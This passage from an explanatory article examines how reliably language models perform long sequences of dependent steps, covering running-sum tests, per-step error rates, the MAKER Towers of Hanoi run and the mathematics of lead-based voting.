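The researchers offer two explanations. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken their tendency to simply continue the context. The software also deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. When the researchers read the models' working, they found no references to earlier totals. The models were presumably adding up all the earlier words again at each turn, which would make turn 100 a hundred-step calculation but avoid relying on an earlier total that contained errors.

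Asking an ordinary model for a chain of thought (written working before the answer) did not have this effect. Gemma3 models stopped writing any working when their earlier turns contained none, so the researchers had to add program-generated working to the history. The models' accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. This result is harder to interpret than the others because an error in the working can be a wrong lookup or a wrong addition, and the two may have different effects.

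Some reasoning models may lack the resistance of the Qwen3 models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution before asking them to solve problems such as the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Some models did worse than they had without the draft, even when they had correctly judged it to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, remained strongly affected, while models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than they had without a draft.

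Sinha and colleagues also tried three remedies that require no new training. Keeping only the most recent turns worked best, and let Gemma3 12B continue for longer. This works for a running sum because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. Deleting old turns both shortens the context and removes errors, so the improvement doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Deleting the record of a mistake may do harm when the mistake has had consequences. If an agent has booked the wrong flight, clearing its history does not cancel the booking. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that experiments on self-conditioning could not separate the record of an error from its effects, because they used artificial histories with no surrounding environment. In an experiment it describes, deleting a failed step and retrying made an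 agent repeat the failed call most often and did not raise its success rate.

The second remedy was to tell the model to check its previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before every update. Gemma3 models with a chain of thought improved in the early turns, but the checks used so much of the context that accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

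The third was majority voting. At each turn, the researchers sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B, enough to match the token count of one chain-of-thought answer, and kept the most common one. Voting helped only slightly, much less than a chain of thought or a larger model did. This result needs careful interpretation because Meyerson and colleagues later relied on voting for their million-step run. Here, all the samples for a turn were generated from the same long history, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

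### How many steps fit in one answer?

A long task can be split into many short turns or a few long ones. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed, varied the number of words per turn, and found no division that suited every model. Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3 12B did best with very many or very few turns and did badly in between. A model's step count therefore applies only to a particular way of dividing the task.

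To test the most capable models of the time, the researchers put all the words into one turn and asked only for the final sum. They searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer without any working, including DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), could not get past six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of V3, managed more than 100.

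The table gives the results for four leading reasoning models of 2025. The last two columns apply the constant-error formula to them.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 370 |

At its implied error rate, even GPT-5 would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁴ of completing a million steps. All four models could do a single step without difficulty, but GPT-5 carried out five times as many steps as the runner-up and 18 times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

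The individual figures are rough because the researchers, to save money, used only 20 to 50 runs per frontier model. If a model gets 16 of 20 sums right, the 95% interval for its accuracy extends from 56% to 94%, so the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could be due to chance. GPT-5's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

These single-turn figures also measure something different from Qwen3-32B's 15 turns. In the multi-turn test, one wrong total ends the error-free run. In the single-turn test, only the final sum counts, so a reasoning model can correct a mistake in its working without penalty. The implied error rates therefore include only uncorrected mistakes.

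Sinha and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that a list does not have to be added up in sequence. In theory, a transformer could add all the numbers at once in a fixed number of layers. A future model might learn to do this, and it would then score well without being able to carry out a long series of dependent steps. A simpler shortcut is to count how often each word appears and multiply, since the dictionary has only 100 words and a list of 2,176 contains each one about 22 times on average. The multi-turn version is less vulnerable to these shortcuts because the model has to report each total before it sees the next word.

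As a check, the researchers replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices, which are small grids of four numbers, and asked for the product of a list of them. Computer scientists generally believe that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot compute such products for arbitrarily long lists. Models that answered without working failed to multiply even two matrices, and those with working did substantially better. The models failed in a similar order on the running sum. However, each step is harder here than in the running sum because one matrix product takes several multiplications and additions, and later steps are harder than earlier ones because the numbers grow.

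The researchers consider success on the running sum necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In such tasks, an agent often has many possible actions, which may differ in difficulty, and it can depart from a plan and still be right. The researchers also say that their results describe current models and could change with training on the task.

### Steps and human working time

Sinha and colleagues took the 50% threshold for horizon length from METR, but METR measures a task by how long a person needs for it. If a person needs five seconds to look up a word and add its number, GPT-5's 2,176 steps would take them about three hours. A programmer might spend as long tracking down a fault and then change one line of code. By METR's measure these tasks are equally long, though one consists of thousands of trivial steps and the other of a few difficult decisions. METR's *Time Horizon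 1.1 (Current)* uses more tasks than the original version of March 2025 but the same method, so it can't be converted into a number of steps either.

*The Horizon Gap* treats the number of decisions as a property of the task and the time horizon as a measure of what a system can do. In real work, Wang and colleagues note, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run may be a sign of trouble. They also describe a run whose length gives little indication of how serious the agent's mistake was. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, and only two changed anything outside the agent. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

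### Later tests of long chains

The limit of about six steps without written working has changed little in later measurements. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that state-of-the-art models could reliably follow information through five or six links when they had to answer without a chain of thought. The tasks are different, so the similar numbers may be partly a coincidence.

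*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports an apparently contrary result from testing sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple logical rules (A implies B, B implies C and so on) up to 128 steps long. All five instruction-tuned models, which normally give short answers, scored 100% at 128 steps. Some reasoning models did worse, and one small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 70%. Following an unbroken chain of rules requires no arithmetic or running total, and a model might even answer correctly by recognising that the rules form one connected chain, without following each link. The result shows that a small model does not fail simply because a task has many steps, but it is weak evidence about tasks in which every step changes the state.

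The kind of state matters a great deal, as Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, found when they gave five models three tasks of 5 to 50 steps. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a specialised reasoning model. One task rearranged objects on a three-by-three grid. Another changed the values of seven variables. In the third, the model had to work out alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where one new alliance can imply several others. The success rates per step that the researchers fitted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet correspond to the following horizons:

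| Task | Fitted success rate per step | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on a grid | 0.929 | 9 |
| Seven variables | 0.987 | 53 |
| Alliances and rivalries | 0.863 | 5 |

The same model's horizon varies by a factor of eleven across the tasks, partly because a step in the third task can change many relationships at once and so involves more work than a step in the others.

A constant error rate fits the results for the seven variables well. The fitted rate predicts that Claude would be right in 52% of trials at 50 steps, and it was right in 55%. A constant rate fits the grid results badly. It predicts 48% at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. A mixture of easy and hard trials would produce this pattern, as in Zhao's objection to METR's curves.

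Errors can also concentrate in one part of a step. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes of small open-weight models on seven tasks into types. In each task, one or two types accounted for most errors and for most of the growth in errors as chains got longer. One task required a model to follow 50 actions by named people and work out whether something had changed an odd or even number of times. Recalling the wrong name caused 78.6% of the mistakes. For that model, finding the next name more reliably would prevent far more mistakes than better arithmetic or logic.

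Newer models still fail most problems when a long chain of steps also requires planning. *LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Frontier models can handle each step separately, but solving a whole problem can take tens or hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the benchmark's release, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. These scores cannot be compared with GPT-5's 2,176 steps, because GPT-5 was given the plan, while *LongCoT* requires models to plan their own way through interdependent steps.

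*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests a model that is given the plan. The model, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight reasoning model that had to carry out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit code. Ordinary programs did the arithmetic. The model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next without error, since a single wrong digit makes the final code wrong.

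On one provider's servers, the model produced the correct code in 21 of 34 completed runs (62%), or about one error in 400 calls if errors were equally likely at every call. Pai and Xian left out another 71 runs with the same provider that ended without producing any code. They had aborted some of these during development, while others went into loops or stopped early. If all 105 runs count, the success rate is 20%. The rate for a fair set of attempts is probably between 20% and 62%, so the experiment is better evidence that the model can carry out 196 exact steps than that it can do so reliably. Several of the failed runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, which would be very unlikely if the errors were random.

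The model succeeded only if its earlier working stayed in the context. When Pai and Xian moved that working into the visible part of the model's replies, it still failed, usually within the first 24 calls. The text was available in either place, so the model may depend on finding its working where training had put it. Its need for earlier working seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, where Qwen3 models coped well although the software deleted theirs, but deleting history can evidently help one model and make another fail.

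Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looked more closely at what happens to the state. Serval had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs.

Error rates differed between the parts of each step. The counter never failed in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Some codes in the second half had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, and the model also began to report new codes as repeats.

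Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, while the text had little or no effect on the other calculations. Adding a list of the codes seen so far, which was meant to help, also made the counter fail in every run.

In another experiment, Serval added ten to the counter once partway through each of 20 runs. The model never corrected the error and kept counting from the wrong value. Each later update is still correct by Sinha and colleagues' definition, because it adds one to the previous value. A single wrong state can therefore make all later answers wrong even if the model makes no further mistake. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the updates themselves get worse.

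When Serval put the correct count in front of each new message, the model returned to that count within one or two steps in every run. With the same kind of reminder, the irrelevant text caused no failures in 20 runs, compared with failures in 15 runs without it. These results come from one small model on one simple task. The reminders also came from a program that already had the correct count, whereas in most real tasks the state has to come from the model's own previous answer.

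## What changes when every step gets a fresh model call?

In the MAKER system, Meyerson and colleagues gave each of the 1,048,575 moves in the twenty-disk puzzle its own model call. Each call receives the state from the model's previous answer and little else. They call this one-step decomposition "maximal agentic decomposition". It is one of three parts of MAKER, along with voting on each step and discarding suspicious answers, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) by Cognizant, the technology company whose AI lab built the system with the University of Texas at Austin.

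The definition needs three lines. Let xᵢ be the state after i steps and M the model. Then

rᵢ₊₁ ~ M(φ(xᵢ))

aᵢ₊₁ = ψₐ(rᵢ₊₁)

xᵢ₊₁ = ψₓ(rᵢ₊₁)

The template φ is a fixed text with blanks. The software fills the blanks with the current state to make a prompt, and the model returns a reply r (the sign ~ marks a random draw). Two short programs, the extractors ψₐ and ψₓ, search the reply for the action a and the new state x. The software then puts the new state into the template and repeats the cycle until the last step.

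The same scheme works with m steps per call. One-step decomposition sets m to 1, single-pass generation puts all the steps into one call, and the batches that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried lie in between.

### One move through the prompt

Every prompt in the experiment begins with the rules of the puzzle, a solved three-disk example and the format for the answer, followed by the two-rule procedure for an even number of disks. Only the last part changes from call to call. It gives the previous move and the current state, with the disks on each peg listed from bottom to top. The prompt must include the previous move because the procedure depends on which disk moved last.

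At step 950,202 of the million-step run, the previous move had taken disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1. The state before and after the step was:

| | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 5 4 1 | 17 16 7 2 | 20 19 18 15 14 13 12 11 10 9 8 3 |
| After | 6 5 4 | 17 16 7 2 1 | 20 19 18 15 14 13 12 11 10 9 8 3 |

The model's reply took 256 tokens. The model determined that disk 1 had to move clockwise because disk 2 had moved last. It located disk 1 on peg 0, moved it to peg 1 and updated the lists. The last two lines of the reply gave the move, [1, 0, 1] (disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 1), and the three new lists.

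The extractors find the last "move =" and "next_state =" in the reply and copy what follows each. In the million-step run, the software discarded any reply whose lists did not contain each of the twenty disks exactly once, but it did not check whether the move was legal or whether the new state followed from it. The next call therefore starts from whatever arrangement an accepted reply contains. In this case, its prompt would show that disk 1 has just moved and that the other two pegs have disks 4 and 3 on top, so the only move left is disk 3 onto disk 4.

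In the prompt's solved three-disk example, disk 1 moves counterclockwise, which is correct for an odd number of disks but contradicts the procedure a few lines later. A model that imitated the example instead of following the procedure would move disk 1 the wrong way.

### What isolation removes and what it adds

With a separate call for each step, the prompt for the last move is about as long as the prompt for the first. Each answer can also be short. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a single answer listing the whole solution would take about ten million tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Apple's test allowed. Because the context doesn't grow, separate calls avoid any loss of accuracy that a growing context would cause. The model also doesn't see its earlier replies, which prevents self-conditioning, where a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own.

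However, a mistake in the state still carries over to later calls. If one call puts a disk on the wrong peg, the next call receives that arrangement as the current state, with no record of the correct one. A model working in one long context could at least look back and notice the mistake. *LEAD*'s main objection to the method is that a local error is irreversible once the history is gone.

Isolation also makes the model write more. Shojaee and colleagues asked only for a list of moves, whereas each MAKER call must also return the complete new state. Over the whole puzzle, the model copies about 21 million disk numbers, and a single disk listed on the wrong peg can ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to create more points of failure, but they found that the benefits of decomposition and error correction outweighed this drawback. An ordinary program could have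 applied each move without error, but Meyerson and colleagues gave the models no tools because they wanted to measure what the models could do alone.

Copying the state seems to have been easier than choosing the move. *LEAD* tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on isolated Towers of Hanoi steps, and most of the model's errors came from choosing the wrong move, not from updating the lists. The paper suggests that numbering the disks helps, because each disk has its own number and the model can't easily lose its place. A puzzle whose pieces all look alike would not offer that help.

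Repeating the reasoning at every step uses far more tokens than writing one list. The model that Meyerson and colleagues chose averaged about 540 tokens per step, or some 560 million for a single pass through the puzzle.

### Measuring the error rate of single steps

Because a full run is expensive, Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of steps. A program can compute the correct state before any move, so they did not have to play the game up to that point. They could send thousands of unrelated steps to a model in one batch, which is cheaper and faster than running them in order, and check the answers against the known solution.

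The limits on length and format were lenient at this stage. A model could write up to 2,048 tokens per step, and the extractor repaired common formatting mistakes, such as a missing bracket at the end of a list. The table gives the estimated error rates. The last column uses the formula for a constant error rate to show how many steps each model would have an even chance of completing without an error if it answered each step once, without voting.

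| Model | Error rate per step | 50% horizon without voting (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 385 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 315 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 1 | 0.40% | 173 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.42% | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 2 |
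| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0 |

The two best results are too close to tell apart. One check used 10,000 random steps. At an error rate of 0.22%, a sample that size contains about 22 errors, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.33%. The rate for o3-mini falls well inside that interval.

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that relatively small non-reasoning models can have error rates comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, and may suit this kind of work better. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one model, gpt-4.1-mini, with o3-mini at its lowest reasoning effort. The other non-reasoning models did much worse. Cognizant also counts gpt-oss-20B, which is a reasoning model, among the successful non-reasoning models.

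The "non-reasoning" model in this comparison, gpt-4.1-mini, still works through each move in writing before it answers, as it did at step 950,202, although OpenAI did not train it to produce a long chain of working. It used an average of 538 tokens per step, and o3-mini used 535. Sinha and colleagues found that models forbidden to write any working could not reliably add more than six numbers. The Hanoi result is consistent with this, since gpt-4.1-mini could write out its working. It suggests that when a step is small and the procedure is in the prompt, a few hundred tokens of ordinary working can do as well as a reasoning model's.

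Model size doesn't predict the ranking either. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and gpt-oss-20B about 20 billion, yet their error rates are nearly the same, and Qwen3-235B gets almost a quarter of the steps wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted longer, but only compared models within the same family. Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, gpt-4.1-nano is wrong about 160 times as often as the larger gpt-4.1-mini. Anyone planning a long run would have to measure the error rate of the model they intend to use on the step it will perform.

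### Do more disks make a step harder?

The error rates stayed nearly constant as the researchers added disks. This is probably the most important preliminary measurement, because the plan for the large run depends on it. If each added disk had made a single move noticeably harder, the researchers couldn't have used rates from smaller puzzles to predict the rate at twenty disks, and the number of votes needed might have become impractically large.

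This result also bears on the argument over Apple's results, where the list of moves and the state grew together. Here the state grows but each answer still contains one move, and accuracy holds. So increasing the number of disks does little by itself to reduce accuracy, at least for a model that has the two rules in its prompt. The more likely causes of the collapse in Apple's results are the length of the run, the growing context, or the more demanding recursive method that Apple supplied.

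*LEAD* provides independent support from a different model. It sampled 25 answers from o4-mini for each step in puzzles of up to twelve disks, and no step had an estimated error rate above 8%, or two wrong answers out of 25. This is an upper limit across individual steps, so it isn't comparable to the averages in the table. With only 25 samples per step, the true error rate on some steps could still be 20% or more.

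### The conditions behind these rates

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on steps that all began from a correct state. This is the right test for predicting an error-free run, since every state is correct until the first mistake. It doesn't measure how a model would behave after a mistake, when it might face an arrangement of disks that never occurs in the proper solution, so the rates would be a poor guide to a task that can continue after errors.

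The models were also given the procedure. Cognizant describes MAKER as execution of "a known plan". The error rates are for applying two rules to a list of disks, and they don't show how often gpt-4.1-mini would pick the right move if it had to work out a strategy from the position alone.

A random sample of ten thousand steps covers only about 1% of the twenty-disk puzzle, so it can also miss rare problems. If ten of the million steps were so hard that the model always got them wrong, the sample would miss all ten about 91% of the time. The average error rate would look the same, but the full run would fail.

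Meyerson and colleagues partly addressed this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong both times. If the errors came from steps the model always fails, the same twenty or so would have failed in both runs, so most of the errors must be occasional slips. That is encouraging for a method that relies on asking the model again. But the rest of the million steps, which neither run covered, could still include a handful that the model always fails.

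### Why isolation is not enough

At an error rate of 0.22% per step, a single pass through the twenty-disk puzzle would contain about 2,300 errors on average, and the chance of making no errors is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰³. Without voting, gpt-4.1-mini would finish eight disks without a mistake 57% of the time and nine disks 32% of the time.

Those are respectable scores for a small model. DeepSeek-R1's score at eight disks in Apple's test implied an error rate about three times as high. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the simpler procedure may explain as much of the improvement as the fresh calls do. *LEAD* later compared isolated steps with longer answers from the same models. Even if isolation accounted for all of the improvement, a third of the error rate would allow runs only about three times as long, while going from eight disks to twenty takes more than four thousand times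 as many moves.

The error rate of gpt-4.1-mini is about 45,000 times too high for a 95% chance of finishing without an error, and no model in the table comes close to the required rate. Isolation keeps the error rate from rising during a run and cuts the task into pieces small enough to repeat cheaply, but something else has to bring the rate down.

### Projected costs and the choice of model

MAKER asks for each step several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. A less accurate model needs a larger lead and therefore more calls. Meyerson and colleagues used the error rates to calculate the lead that would give a 95% chance of an error-free run, and the cost of that run at late-2025 prices.

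| Model | Output tokens per step | Price per million output tokens | Votes ahead (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 1,104 | $0.20 | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 538 | $1.60 | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 1 | 580 | $1.60 | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 535 | $4.40 | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen3-235B | 449 | $0.60 | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,004 | $1.70 | 6 | $14,600 |
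| Kimi K2 | 925 | $3.00 | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 842 | $0.40 | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 588 | $5.00 | 12 | $71,200 |

Llama-3.2-3B has no projection because voting only helps a model that is right more often than it is wrong.

The cost of the whole run depends on a model's error rate as well as its price per token. Tokens from gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much as those from gpt-4.1-mini, but the whole run would cost twelve times as much, because gpt-4.1-nano errs on more than a third of steps and so needs a lead of 29 votes. The o3-mini model has a slightly lower error rate than gpt-4.1-mini but still needs a lead of three votes, so paying more for it brings no benefit. Meyerson and colleagues add that a reasoning model with a higher price per token than any in the table would cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if it never made a mistake, because the run would still require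 a million calls.

Lowering the temperature also mattered. At temperature 1, gpt-4.1-mini has an error rate of 0.40%, just high enough to require a fourth vote, and the projected cost rises by $1,400.

Although gpt-oss-20B was about half the price of gpt-4.1-mini, the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because they found OpenAI's own service more dependable than together.ai, the company hosting gpt-oss-20B. gpt-oss-20B was also projected to need nearly seven million calls, compared with a little over three million for gpt-4.1-mini, so there would have been more than twice as many chances for an unreliable connection to interrupt the run.

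## How does voting at each step reduce the error rate?

If a model gets a step right nearly every time, asking again after an error will usually produce the right answer. MAKER therefore asks for each step several times and accepts an answer only when it has a clear lead in votes. A model that errs about once in 500 steps would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million steps, but requiring a three-vote lead makes it almost certain to succeed. This works only if errors are occasional and a second call is unlikely to repeat them.

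### The voting rule

Meyerson and colleagues call their rule first-to-ahead-by-k voting. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It sends the prompt to the model and extracts the move and the new state from the reply. If the reply looks suspect, for example because it is too long, the software discards it and asks again.
2. It adds one vote for that answer. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly.
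3. If the answer now has at least k more votes than every other answer, the software accepts it and goes on to the next step. Otherwise, it returns to the first instruction.

In this invented example, a vote with k = 3 decides the ninth move of the four-disk game. Disks 3, 2 and 1 are on peg 1, disk 4 is on peg 2, and disk 4 moved last. The right answer, A, moves disk 1 clockwise to peg 2. Answer B moves disk 1 to peg 0. Answer C gives the right move but lists disk 1 on the wrong peg afterwards.

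| Call | Answer | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The software accepts A after six calls. If the first three replies had all been A, it would have stopped after three. The software therefore makes extra calls only on steps where the answers disagree.

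### The chance that the right answer wins

No exact formula is known for the winner of such a race when there are many possible answers. Meyerson and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. Each vote then goes to the right answer with probability p and to the wrong one with probability 1 − p.

This is a version of the gambler's ruin, an old problem in which two gamblers start with k dollars each and the loser of each round pays the winner a dollar. The game ends when one gambler is k wins ahead, because the other has then lost everything. Lengyel (2009), in *Gambler's ruin and winning a series by m games*, studies the same problem as a sports series that lasts until one team has m more wins than the other.

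A short argument from Lengyel gives the chance that the right answer wins. Suppose k = 3 and the votes come in the order right, wrong, right, right, right. This sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p). If every vote is reversed, the wrong answer wins, and that sequence has probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second.

The same ratio holds for every pair of mirror-image races, however long, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. The overall odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))³, or (p/(1 − p))^k for any lead k. Converting the odds into a probability gives

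P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model with p = 0.6 picks the right answer 60% of the time with a single vote and 77% of the time when voting continues until one answer leads by three votes. At p = 0.998, the same rule gives odds of 499³ to 1, or about 124 million to 1, in favor of the right answer.

Because the ratio doesn't depend on how many votes are cast, an answer that wins after nine votes is as likely to be right as one that wins after three, but only if p is known and is the same at every step. In practice, needing many votes is a reason to suspect that the step is unusually hard for the model.

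### Why use a lead instead of a fixed number of votes?

Suppose there are two candidate answers, A and B, and one of them is right. If each vote is right with probability p = 0.998, a vote for A is 499 times as likely when A is right as when B is right. Each vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is right by 499, and each vote for B divides them by 499. A vote for A and a vote for B cancel out, so a score of 3–0 is as strong evidence for A as 10–7.

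Stopping at a fixed lead therefore means stopping at a fixed level of confidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this procedure in the 1940s as the sequential probability ratio test. It needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates, which is the reason Meyerson and colleagues give for using a lead.

A simpler rule than requiring a lead of three votes would be to accept the first answer that gets three votes. At p = 0.998, both rules need just over three votes per step on average. But the simpler rule can accept a wrong answer by three votes to one or three to two, so it makes about ten times as many errors. Over 1,048,575 steps, it would have a 92% chance of making no errors, compared with 99.2% for a lead of three. Lengyel reports a similar advantage for lead rules in contests between nearly equal teams. A series that requires a set number of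 wins, like baseball's World Series, magnifies a small difference in ability about a fifth less than a lead rule with the same average length.

### How large a lead does a long task need?

A task of s steps is free of errors only if the right answer wins at every step. If the steps are equally difficult and independent, the chance of this is

P(no errors) = (1 + b^k)^(−s), where b = (1 − p)/p

To find the smallest lead that gives at least a target probability t, start from the requirement

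(1 + b^k)^(−s) ≥ t

Raising both sides to the power −1/s reverses the inequality, because the exponent is negative:

1 + b^k ≤ t^(−1/s)

Subtract one and take logarithms:

k ln(b) ≤ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1)

When p is above 0.5, b is below one and ln(b) is negative. Dividing by it reverses the inequality again:

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln(b)

The required lead is the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition. The appendix of the MAKER paper gives the same formula, but the first inequality in its derivation is reversed, so it requires a success probability of at most t instead of at least t. The next line is correct, so the mistake doesn't affect the result.

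For a long task, t^(−1/s) − 1 is very nearly −ln(t)/s. With a target of 95%, the condition becomes

k ≥ (ln(s) + 2.97) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The next table shows the effect for p = 0.998, which is close to the success rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for gpt-4.1-mini.

| Lead k | Errors after voting | Longest task with a 95% chance of no errors | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
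|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | 25 steps | about e^−2099 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 12,800 steps | 1.5% | 2.01 |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 6.4 million steps | 99.2% | 3.01 |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 3.2 billion steps | 99.998% | 4.02 |

The figure e^−2099 is about 1 in 10⁹¹². Raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by 499 and allows a task 499 times as long, while adding only about one call per step.

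Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the expected number of errors from about 2,100 without voting to about four. The run would still fail more than 98% of the time, because a single error makes it fail. A lead of three reduces the expected number of errors to less than 0.01.

Choosing three also leaves some room for error in the estimate of p. Three votes are enough for a 95% chance of success if the error rate is below about 0.364%. The 95% interval for gpt-4.1-mini lies entirely below that limit.

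### The number of calls

Each vote moves the right answer's lead up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p. On average, the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote. When the right answer nearly always wins, reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If one call costs c, the whole task costs about

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

In the worked example, this comes to about 3.16 million votes. Lengyel's count of the possible sequences also implies that about 6,300 of the 1,048,575 steps should need more than three votes, and about 38 should need more than five. The chance that at least one step needs more than seven is about one in five.

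Because the required lead k grows with ln(s), the total number of votes grows with s ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps s. For a 95% chance of success over 1,000 steps, a model that errs on one step in ten needs a lead of five and about 6,250 votes. For a million steps, it needs a lead of eight and about 10 million votes, so a task 1,000 times as long takes 1,600 times as many votes.

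The time a run takes grows more slowly than its cost. The software can request several votes on a step at once, so if enough calls can run in parallel, the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, s. The steps still have to run in order, because each prompt includes the state that the vote on the previous step produced.

The cost depends far more on the model's accuracy than on the length of the task. The next table gives the lead and the number of votes needed for a 95% chance of completing 1,048,575 steps.

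| Success rate per step | Lead k | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 421 | about 21,000 |

A less accurate model needs a larger lead and also builds it more slowly, because wrong votes cancel more of the right ones. Both effects become severe as the model's accuracy on a step approaches 0.5.

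Meyerson and colleagues suggest a shortcut for choosing a model: pick the one with the lowest c/p, the cost per call divided by the success rate. This can be badly misleading. The c/p of gpt-4.1-nano is about 40% lower than that of gpt-4.1-mini, but nano's projected run costs far more. The shortcut leaves out k and replaces 2p − 1 with p, which is harmless only when all the models compared are highly accurate.

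### Why does voting fail on long blocks?

The same voting rule could apply to blocks of steps instead of single steps. If each call carries out m steps, a reply counts as a vote for the right answer only if all m steps are right, which has probability p^m.

Meyerson and colleagues again assume a single rival, here a block of m steps with one particular mistake. The right block has probability p^m and the rival has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1), so the odds between them are p to 1 − p, the same as between a right and a wrong move in a single step.

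However, fewer replies match either of the two. Together they have a probability of only p^(m−1), and the model treats every other reply like a tied game in a sports series, which takes time but leaves the lead unchanged. The average cost of the whole task becomes

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

At p = 0.998, the extra factor p^−(m−1) has the following values:

| Steps per call m | Chance that a whole reply is right | Extra cost factor |
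|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 million | 5 × 10⁸ |

With 10,000 steps per call, nearly every reply contains several mistakes, and two replies almost never contain the same ones, so the votes scatter over different answers and none gets ahead. When the software votes on each step separately, a mistake spoils only one vote on one step, whereas in a block of 10,000 it also wastes the other 9,999 steps in that reply.

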